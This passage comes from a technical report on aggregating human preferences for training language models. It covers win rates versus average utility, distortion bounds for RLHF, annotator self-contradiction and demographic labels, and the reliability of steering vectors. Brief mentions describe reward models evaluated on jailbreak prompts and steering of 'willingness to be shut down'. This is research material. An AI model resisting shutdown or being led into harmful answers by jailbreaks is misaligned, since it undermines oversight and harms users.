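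| Users who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count with β = 1 | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average utility and the highest Borda count. The margin is small because these users choose noisily. If they always chose the answer they preferred, medium would win two-thirds of its comparisons.

The ranking also depends on which other answers the developer sampled. In another of their examples, one answer has an average utility of 5 and a rival has 4.5. If a third answer's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, the rival ranks above the better answer, even with unlimited data. This resembles the safety evaluation in which model A's pooled failure rate depended on its mix of prompts. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies can have a similar effect, because several paraphrases of one answer give it more weight as an opponent.

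Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible replies as options and estimated the utility of each for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count put the third option first, although each group ranked it second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The utility estimates depend on an assumed model of choice, and the researchers selected this question as an illustration.

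### When the winner has the lower average utility

Win rates can differ from average utility even when there are only two answers, A and B. Let *L* be one user's utility for A minus their utility for B. If many users each make one comparison, the pooled win rate converges to the mean of σ(β*L*), whereas the difference in average utility is the mean of *L*. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) points out that the two can favour different answers because σ is curved.

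For example, let β be 10, and suppose 60% of users have *L* = +0.2 and 40% have *L* = −0.8. The majority choose A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and the minority almost never do, since σ(−8) is 0.03%. A therefore wins 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 0.03%, or about 53% of comparisons. But the mean of *L* is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2, so B is better on average by 0.2. The minority's preference is four times as strong, but users who already reject A nearly every time cannot lower its win rate much by disliking it more.

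The win rate would also be 53% if every user had *L* = +0.011, a tiny preference for A. With one comparison per user, no amount of data can distinguish these populations. The win rate does still limit the possible mean difference, as with the Duncan–Davis bounds. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a 53% win rate at β = 10 is compatible with any mean difference from about −0.29 to +0.36. That range includes zero, so the win rate does not establish which answer is better on average.

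If these users chose more noisily, the majority vote would agree with average utility. At β = 1, they would choose A only 45% of the time. The curve σ is almost straight near zero, so when choices are noisy, a person who feels twice as strongly shifts the win rate by about twice as much. In this population, the majority switches to A when β rises above about 8. Training annotators to choose more consistently could therefore make the pooled data less informative about how strongly people feel.

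Other kinds of data can provide information that single choices lack. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they see a larger difference between the options. Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated comparisons by the same user can also recover the ranking by average utility.

### Would a bad fit reveal the problem?

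A developer might hope to detect a mixed population by how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits its choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for a data set to fit the model, however the data were produced. Each answer must have a positive number *h* such that the odds of A beating B are always *h*(A)/*h*(B). The odds of A beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

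Pooling the preferences of people who each follow the model can break this rule. Suppose that half of users are indifferent between three answers, while for the other half β*u* is 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. A then beats B in 69% of the pooled comparisons, and B beats C equally often. Multiplying the odds implies that A beats C in 83%, but the true figure is 74%.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the condition holds if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A developer who creates winners by editing losers therefore has reason to doubt the model. When the condition fails, training converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, with more weight on pairs that the developer compared more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when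 the data met the condition and 6.6 points when they did not.

A reward model can fit pooled preferences well even when users disagree. A comparison of two answers yields only one win rate, so some score difference always matches it perfectly, including in the example where 40% of users strongly prefer the losing answer. A bad fit does not prove that users disagree either, because one person with inconsistent preferences could also produce it.

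### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each answer, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)/√(*s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>²))

Another version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. In both versions, when an answer's distribution is wide, its value seems to depend on hidden context. The method also gives an *r*² for a whole data set, which is the variance of the answers' mean scores divided by the total variance. It has the same form as the η² in Robinson's formula, with answers as the groups.

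The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public data set in which annotators judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They did not give the reward model labels showing which criterion applied to which pair. In the version with means and standard deviations, *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value showed that the method had detected the conflict between the criteria without those labels.

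They then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The last column shows how often each model agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
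| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, combined data, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring means judging an answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which penalises answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. The improvement comes from this step, since the categorical model without it did worse than the standard one. The test covered only how reward models rank prepared answers. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

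Distributional learning cannot recover average utility in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any fixed method of turning comparisons into scores will rank answers wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data. In the 60/40 example, the version with means and standard deviations would still give A the higher mean, because Φ exceeds 1/2 only when μ<sub>A</sub> is larger than μ<sub>B</sub>. A wide distribution is best treated as a reason to examine an answer more closely, and it may reflect one person's inconsistency as well as disagreement between people.

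### How much average utility can a developer lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion. Its numerator is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, where a policy is a rule for choosing answers, possibly at random. Its denominator is the average utility of the policy that the training method produces. They consider all populations with utilities between 0 and 1 and take the worst case. If each user gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

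(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10.

We can illustrate the population in the proof with numbers. Suppose β is 10 and 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 95.2% get 0.01 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. Almost every member of the minority votes for the special answer, while the majority is nearly indifferent and votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of the others, but we can't detect this difference from the comparisons.

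The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can do worse than this minimum. If nothing restrains the language model, RLHF trains it to give the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or about 25 at β = 10. They also prove that the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to β.

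In practice, developers limit how far the language model can move from its starting version, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. This is because the limit may put a popular answer out of reach, while the scores of the remaining answers still mostly reflect how they fared against it. If developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain correlated ways, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

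Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that does not use scores. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion, with or without a limit on how far the model can move. That makes it safer than RLHF, but it cannot recover information that the comparisons never contained, so in the 60/40 example it would still choose A.

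These bounds are for worst-case populations, so they are not estimates of the loss in any deployed chatbot. They also apply outside training. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, as Gölz and colleagues note.

### Personalised or collective rewards

If one score cannot represent everyone, developers could learn a separate one for each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that they should, because pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. Someone whose preferences on formality, level of detail and style are all in the minority gets a model that suits them badly on all three. She cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised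 language tasks.

Training separate reward models for different users avoids the bias that comes from pooling people who differ, but each model has less data and so a larger random error. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off and considers models that share most of their structure between users, as well as models for clusters of similar users.

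*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which 60 artificial raters were programmed to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, producing 971 comparisons. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing, while separate models for three clusters of raters reached 67.9%. Because the raters' conflicts were built in, the simulation shows that clustering can help when such groups exist, but not how closely real annotators resemble them. It is also poor evidence for the paper's claim that a majority's preferences override those of minorities, because all three groups had 20 members.

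Developers can also adapt a model to groups they already know about. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who prefer different answers. Each user gets a utility of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, but one that adapts to each user's type can reach 1.

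Their algorithm learns a single policy that takes account of a user's groups, which may overlap. For every group at once, the policy's distortion relative to the best uniform policy for that group approaches the bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But the guarantee applies to each group's average, so it does not protect a member whose tastes differ from the rest of the group. The benefit depends on how well the known groups predict preferences.

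The main objection to full personalisation is that some decisions cannot differ between users. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that when a system's decisions affect more than one person, as in the allocation of donor kidneys, aligning it requires some way to reconcile people's preferences. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the same point about a model's baseline safety rules and about shared infrastructure.

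Gârbacea largely accepts this. She would personalise tone, length and technical level, add safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. Someone must still set those boundaries, and she suggests doing so through open deliberation that people can contest. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to decide collectively and by which rule.

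On that view, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit is a mistake only if the developer misinterprets what it represents. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the task as choosing a principled way to combine preferences, since there may be no single true preference to find. The Borda count is one such way, and someone who thinks a mild majority should prevail over a passionate minority could defend choosing A in the 60/40 example. But few developers choose it deliberately. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that they rarely use methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, in RLHF.

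Shirali and colleagues defend average utility instead. A person's choices determine their utilities only up to a constant, so a good rule should give the same ranking if we add 10 to all of one person's utilities. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of utilities pass this kind of test, and equal weights are the natural choice. However, an average ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first answer higher.

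Averaging utility across people also requires a common scale, so that one point means as much to one person as to another. Choices alone cannot establish this scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on β times the difference in utility, so a user who chooses very consistently may care a great deal about the answers or may just be a careful annotator.

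## Can preference data tell lasting disagreement from noise, and do group labels explain it?

If each annotator compares two answers only once, the vote totals can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. Suppose that 1,000 annotators compare the same two answers and 500 choose A. Their preferences may shift from moment to moment, so that they would often choose differently if asked again, and a developer would want to average out that noise. They may instead belong to two camps of 500, each of which would vote the same way every time, in which case the developer would want to personalise the model for each camp. Or they may have had no preference and chosen only because the form required a choice, in which case the developer would want to ask a better question.

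### What anonymous votes determine

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much such votes leave open. Code a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and let *m* be the average answer that one person would give if we could ask them the same question many times. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ is the mean of *m* over people, or how far the population leans towards A.
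- τ is the variance of *m* between people, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

They assume that people without a preference pick an answer by a fair coin toss when the form forces them to choose. The share of votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2, so enough votes determine μ. The other two numbers only have to satisfy

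α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The theorem proves that every combination within these limits produces exactly the same votes. With a 50–50 split, μ is 0 and τ can be anything from 0 to 1. The coin-flippers have τ = 0 and α = 0, the camps have τ = 1 and α = 0, and the people with no preference have τ = 0 and α = 1.

As with the Duncan–Davis bounds, the totals are more informative near the extremes. A 90–10 split gives μ = 0.8, so τ is at most 0.36. For closer votes, more data do not help. If two populations produce the same votes but require different responses, any rule that uses only the votes will give the wrong response at least half the time in one of them. The fair-coin assumption is also favourable, because if people without a preference favour the first answer by an unknown amount, the votes do not even determine μ.

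### Asking the same person twice

The coin-flippers and the camps differ in what happens when someone answers again. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2

where both kinds of disagreement are probabilities. To see why, multiply two answers together. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is half of one minus the average product. For two different people the average product is μ². For one person answering twice it is the average of *m*², which is μ² + τ. Subtracting one probability from the other leaves τ/2.

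| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| No preference, forced to choose | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The 60/40 example at β = 10 | 49.8% | 12.6% | 0.74 |

The gap is zero for the coin-flippers and 50 percentage points, half of the maximum τ, for the camps. The last row is the population from the previous section, in which 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If everyone instead had the same tiny preference for A, the win rate would still be 53%, but users would contradict themselves 49.8% of the time instead of 12.6%. Repeating the comparison once per user is therefore enough to tell the two populations apart.

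A "no preference" button can separate the coin-flippers from the people with no preference, which repeated questions cannot do, because people with no preference would always press it and the coin-flippers never would. But the button alone would not separate the coin-flippers from the camps, so a developer needs repeated questions as well.

The identity is a case of the covariance formula from the start of this report. Here each group is one person, *X* is their first answer and *Y* is their second. If the two answers are independent once we know who is answering, the within-person term is zero and only the between-person term, τ, remains.

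That independence is a strong assumption. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes τ look too large. A passing mood has the same effect if both answers come from the same sitting. τ also includes stable differences other than values, so a large τ does not prove that people hold different values. For example, one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "kind".

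Estimating τ for a single question also takes many people. If 100 annotators answer it twice and about a quarter contradict themselves, the standard error of that share is about 4 percentage points, which gives an error in τ of about 0.09. A developer with only a few labels per question can instead average the gap over many questions, but the resulting average τ does not show which questions divide people.

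### Why annotator identities matter for training

Shirali and colleagues found a similar limit for training methods. They asked whether anonymous comparisons are enough to estimate how much the utility difference between two answers varies across users. They proved that no M-estimator can give a consistent estimate of this variance, which is one that approaches the true value as the data grow. M-estimators pick the values that minimise an average loss over the data, and they include most practical learning methods.

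The variance matters because it gives a first correction to the Bradley–Terry fit. If *L* is a user's utility difference, with β absorbed into it, then the pooled win rate is approximately

σ(mean of *L*) + ½ σ″(mean of *L*) × variance of *L*

where σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. Standard training keeps only the part before the plus sign.

The developer can estimate the variance knowing only which pairs of labels came from the same person, even if the two labels concern different questions. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices, then apply it to the same question twice. This estimates τ/4, the variance of people's probabilities of choosing A. Dividing τ/4 by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an approximate variance of utilities.

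The correction works best when users do not differ too much. In the 60/40 example, the utility differences are +2 and −8, with a mean of −2 and a variance of 24. The formula then gives a win rate of 108%, so the correction is much too large for a population this divided.

Labels from every type of user allow an exact solution. Suppose a panel with one member of each type votes on A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are e raised to the sum of the members' utility differences (A minus B). In the 60/40 example, a panel of five has three members at +2 and two at −8. The sum is −10, so unanimous votes for B are about 22,000 times as common as unanimous votes for A, which matches B's higher average utility.

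But only about one vote in 600 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, a broad class of methods for training a language model directly on such votes can reach the right answer only by ignoring every split vote. They tested the approach on the HH-RLHF data with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous labels matched average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels.

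### How many repeats are enough?

Two answers per person determine μ and τ, but may not determine which option has the higher average utility. Aiyer and Shao asked how many times each person must compare the same pair on the same task.

If someone chooses A with probability *p*, the probability of any particular sequence of *d* answers is a polynomial in *p* of degree *d*. So *d* answers per person cannot distinguish two populations that have the same averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*<sup>*d*</sup>. A person's utility difference is log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β, which is not a polynomial, so its average can differ between those populations, even in sign.

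Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers needed per person grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that no method can do better. The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood and average the estimates, but the number of answers it needs per person grows as 1/Δ². Utility differences cannot exceed 1, so for someone whose true difference is 1, the method caps every overestimate at 1 but keeps every underestimate. Adding more people does not remove this bias.

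One of their better methods takes *W*, the number of a person's *d* answers that favour A, and uses (*H*<sub>*W*</sub> − *H*<sub>*d*−*W*</sub>)/β as the estimate, where *H*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* and *H*<sub>0</sub> is 0. Its bias shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. In the 60/40 example, the expected estimate still favours A with up to seven answers per person, but correctly favours B with eight or more.

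The requirement can be larger than the logarithm suggests, because the constant in front of it depends on β. With *d* answers per person, some populations have average utilities that differ by an amount of order tanh(β/4)<sup>*d*</sup>/*d* but that no method can rank. At β = 1, tanh(β/4) is 0.24, so each extra answer shrinks this gap at least fourfold, but at β = 10 it is 0.987, and the gap shrinks slowly.

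Existing data sets are far from meeting this requirement. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 data set from Chatbot Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each, and a user's votes may all concern different tasks. The number of comparisons needed could be lower than it appears, because another of their algorithms draws the number of repeats at random for each person and task. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average, although it occasionally needed many more from one person.

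### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

A few studies from 2026 measured how often people contradict their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to the design that the identity requires. Its participants compared chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. Ten of them came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases overall, in 74% of those where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

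If every participant chose their favoured answer at the same rate, 68% self-agreement would mean choosing it 80% of the time. That may understate their consistency, because some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the form also offered. The sample is also small, so the 68% could easily be off by ten points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the data don't measure disagreement between people and can't be used to calculate τ.

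Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two existing data sets with ratings out of 100. They counted a contradiction when one annotator's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, this happened in 19.9% of 683 pairs, but the median annotator contradicted themselves on 56.4% of their own pairs. The pooled rate is lower because it gives more weight to annotators with more pairs, who must have been more consistent than the rest. Reading 19.9% as the typical annotator's rate would be an ecological error.

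In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the pooled rate was 35.7%. That figure probably overstates contradiction, because in four of the seven prompt pairs one prompt really was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs with the same meaning, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator scored a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

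Some of these responses look like the forced choices of people with no preference. One PRISM annotator saw a chatbot give the same greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical content, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real opinion. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportion does not apply to annotations in general.

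The contradictions may not cancel out either. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything at 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

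Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty people chose between chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice in 91%. This suggests that many choices are not firmly held, but the 91% figure doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves, because someone who misses a swap might still choose the same way next time.

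Wu's annotators also agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, a 44% rate of disagreement between people. Subtracting the memory study's 32% self-disagreement from that 44% would not give a meaningful value for τ/2, because the two figures come from different people judging different answers.

A developer may not notice unstable labels during training. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

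Annotators can be much steadier on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. Judging similarity may be easier than choosing a preferred answer.

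### How much disagreement lasts

Survey researchers have data that can fully separate lasting disagreement from noise. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. Stable differences between people accounted for 61.2% of the variance in the resulting deviations, and noise for 38.8%. The corresponding share for two-way choices is τ/(1 − μ²), which is 75% in the 60/40 example.

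Of the 61.2 percentage points that were stable, 6.4 came from people's tendency to give high or low answers to everything, and the remaining 54.8 were specific to a person's view of a particular question. The survey covered topics such as economic preferences and support for policies, so the shares may differ for chatbot answers. They still show that noise and lasting disagreement can both be large in the same data.

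Ahn and colleagues also used a language model to predict how people would deviate from the average. On a related data set with participants from the same pool, its predictions captured 2.2% of the variance when given people's demographics and 4.4% when given a long record of their earlier survey answers. If the stable share is similar in that data set, the predictions from demographics captured less than 4% of the lasting disagreement. The low figures partly reflect the model's limitations, since a regression trained on other people's answers to the same question captured 9% using the long records.

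### Do group labels predict individuals?

Age, gender and education appeal to developers because they cost much less to collect than repeated answers. Studies have also found average differences between groups in what people call toxic or offensive. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) examine whether these averages help predict how an individual annotator will label text. They cite Robinson and point out that even if white annotators are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, that need not be true of every white annotator.

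They used 111,780 toxicity labels for online comments from 5,002 people in the United States. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added layers shared by everyone in the same group, testing one demographic attribute at a time. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups, which kept the extra layers but removed their connection to real demographics.

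The group layers did not significantly improve predictions for any group. For women, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. For men, the three scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

The baseline already had about 17 labels per annotator to learn from, so the experiment tested only what a group label adds to a person's own record. A group label could add nothing here and still help predict the answers of someone with no record. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that they did not test combinations of attributes or predictions of aggregated labels.

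Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, tested combinations of demographic attributes on labels from the same source and reached the opposite conclusion. A model with a separate output for each annotator and no demographics had an F1 score of 54.3, while their model, which used eight attributes, scored 64.5. They argue that the earlier null result arose because about 20 labels per annotator are too few to train a separate layer for each one.

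They may be right about that, but their comparison does not isolate the value of demographics. The two models differ in structure as well as in information, and none of the alternatives was a shared model trained on individual labels without demographics. A combination of eight attributes can also come close to identifying one person. Zhang and Çöltekin used different comments for training and testing but did not separate the annotators, and at least 1,765 of the 2,656 people in the toxicity test set also appeared in training. The model could therefore have learned some individuals' habits by using their profiles to identify them.

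### Why the same labels help more with groups

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared predictions for individuals, groups and whole populations on three data sets of offensiveness labels. One version of each language model saw only the post. Another also saw the annotator's demographic profile and reasoned about how such a person might react. The researchers tested some models with prompts alone and trained others on the task. These are averages over models and data sets:

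| | Prompted, post only | Prompted, with profile | Trained, post only | Trained, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: balanced accuracy (higher is better) | 58.7% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Groups: mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Populations: mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive labels. The profiles barely changed it for prompted models and slightly reduced it for trained ones, although another measure of individual accuracy improved a little for prompted models. Errors for groups and populations fell in both settings.

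These results are compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' null result because group differences can be real but small compared with differences within each group. Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same post. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was 63% to 71%.

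Their explanation is that averaging removes individual variation but keeps the group difference. If each person's label departs from its expected value with variance σ² (here a variance, not the logistic function), and these departures are independent, then the expected squared error in predicting the average of *n* people is

the model's own squared error + σ²/*n*

A group label can reduce only the model's own error. This improvement is hard to see for one person because the variance σ² is so large, but it is easier to see for the average of many people, where the variance falls to σ²/*n*.

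Knowing people's groups can barely improve predictions of their individual labels but greatly improve predictions of group averages. Suppose, as an invented example, that 35% of one group and 25% of another group of equal size would call a post offensive. The best guess for any individual is "not offensive", which is right 70% of the time whether or not we know their group. If we predict probabilities instead, knowing the group reduces the squared error by about 1%, from 0.21 to 0.2075. Two members of the same group agree only one percentage point more often than members of different groups. But if we predict the average label of 100 people from each group, knowing the group reduces the squared error by more than half, from about 0.0046 to 0.0021.

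This explanation fits the group results better than the population results. Wang and colleagues found that the profiles also greatly improved the models' estimates of how people in general would react to a post. A model could predict that average reaction perfectly without any demographic information, so these gains need another explanation. One possible cause is that a model that sees only the post has little basis for giving different answers for different annotators, so its average tends towards "everyone" or "no one". Profiles make the answers vary, which could improve the average even if the profiles were wrong. Shuffling the profiles, as the 2023 experiment shuffled groups, would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't include shuffled profiles in the three versions they compare.

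A developer who wants to predict a group's average reaction therefore has reason to use demographic labels, but a person's own past answers are a much better guide to that person's view. In Ahn and colleagues' survey data, a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific differences between people. A language model given a detailed description of the person but not that answer recovered about 10%.

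## Does a steering vector built from averages push every input the same way?

Researchers compute a steering vector by averaging over many inputs, then add it to a model's activations on each new input. The vector is always the same, but its effect varies widely between inputs. In experiments on 36 behaviours, steering shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of inputs, even though the average shift was towards it.

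### How researchers make a steering vector

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced. Suppose the behaviour is a preference for quick rewards, and one prompt offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars in a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The researcher runs the model on this prompt twice, ending it once with "B", the answer that shows the behaviour, and once with "A". Each time she records one layer's activations at the final letter. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a difference *d* for that prompt, and averaging over *n* prompts gives the vector:

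*v* = (1/*n*) Σ *d*<sub>i</sub>, where *d*<sub>i</sub> = *a*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>) − *a*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)

Here *a*(*x*, *y*) is the activation when prompt *x* ends with answer *y*, and *y*<sup>+</sup> is the answer that shows the behaviour. To steer the model, the researcher adds λ*v* to the same layer's activations while the model processes a new prompt. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers away from the behaviour.

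The mean of the differences equals the difference between the means, so *v* depends only on the average activation with the behaviour and the average without it. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that *v* is therefore the same however the activations are paired. Robinson's census percentages had the same limitation, but researchers who make steering vectors have the pairs, so they can check how well *v* matches the difference within each pair.

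One check is the length of *v*. Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel, which makes the average short. Multiplying both sides of the formula by *v* (as a dot product) and dividing by its length ‖*v*‖ gives

‖*v*‖ = average of ‖*d*<sub>i</sub>‖ cos(*d*<sub>i</sub>, *v*)

The cosine is 1 when a difference points the same way as *v*, 0 when it is at right angles to *v*, and −1 when it points the opposite way. Braun found in his master's thesis that individual differences were about twice as long as *v* for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Lengths varied little within a behaviour, so the average cosine must be about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest.

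Even in the easy cases, *v* then accounts for only about a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference. This may be harmless, since much of the rest could reflect the content of a particular question rather than the behaviour. To find out, researchers have to measure the vector's effect on each input.

### How many inputs move the wrong way?

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to test systematically whether a steering vector pushes every input the same way. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as political views, personality and willingness to be shut down. A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next word or symbol. Tan and colleagues took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit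 of the other answer, and measured how steeply this difference rose as they increased λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They called the slope "steerability".

Steerability varied widely between inputs for every behaviour, and some inputs always had a negative slope. These anti-steerable inputs made up almost half of the total for several behaviours. The slopes often formed two separate clusters, one of which could be entirely negative.

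This spread reflects real differences between inputs rather than measurement noise, because a model gives essentially the same logits each time it processes the same prompt with the same vector. However, the count of anti-steerable inputs includes some where the change is too small to alter the model's answer, so it does not measure how often steering causes a wrong choice.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options, but many vectors still worked much better when that answer had a particular letter or word. The favoured letter differed between behaviours, while "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No". These two factors explained much of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

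A simple model shows how a format bias can make half of all inputs anti-steerable. Suppose the vector raises the intended answer's logit gap by 1, but also raises A's logit relative to B's by 3. The gap then changes by 1 + 3 = 4 when the intended answer is A and by 1 − 3 = −2 when it is B. If A and B are each the intended answer half the time, the average change is 1, which is the intended effect, but the gap doesn't change by 1 on any input.

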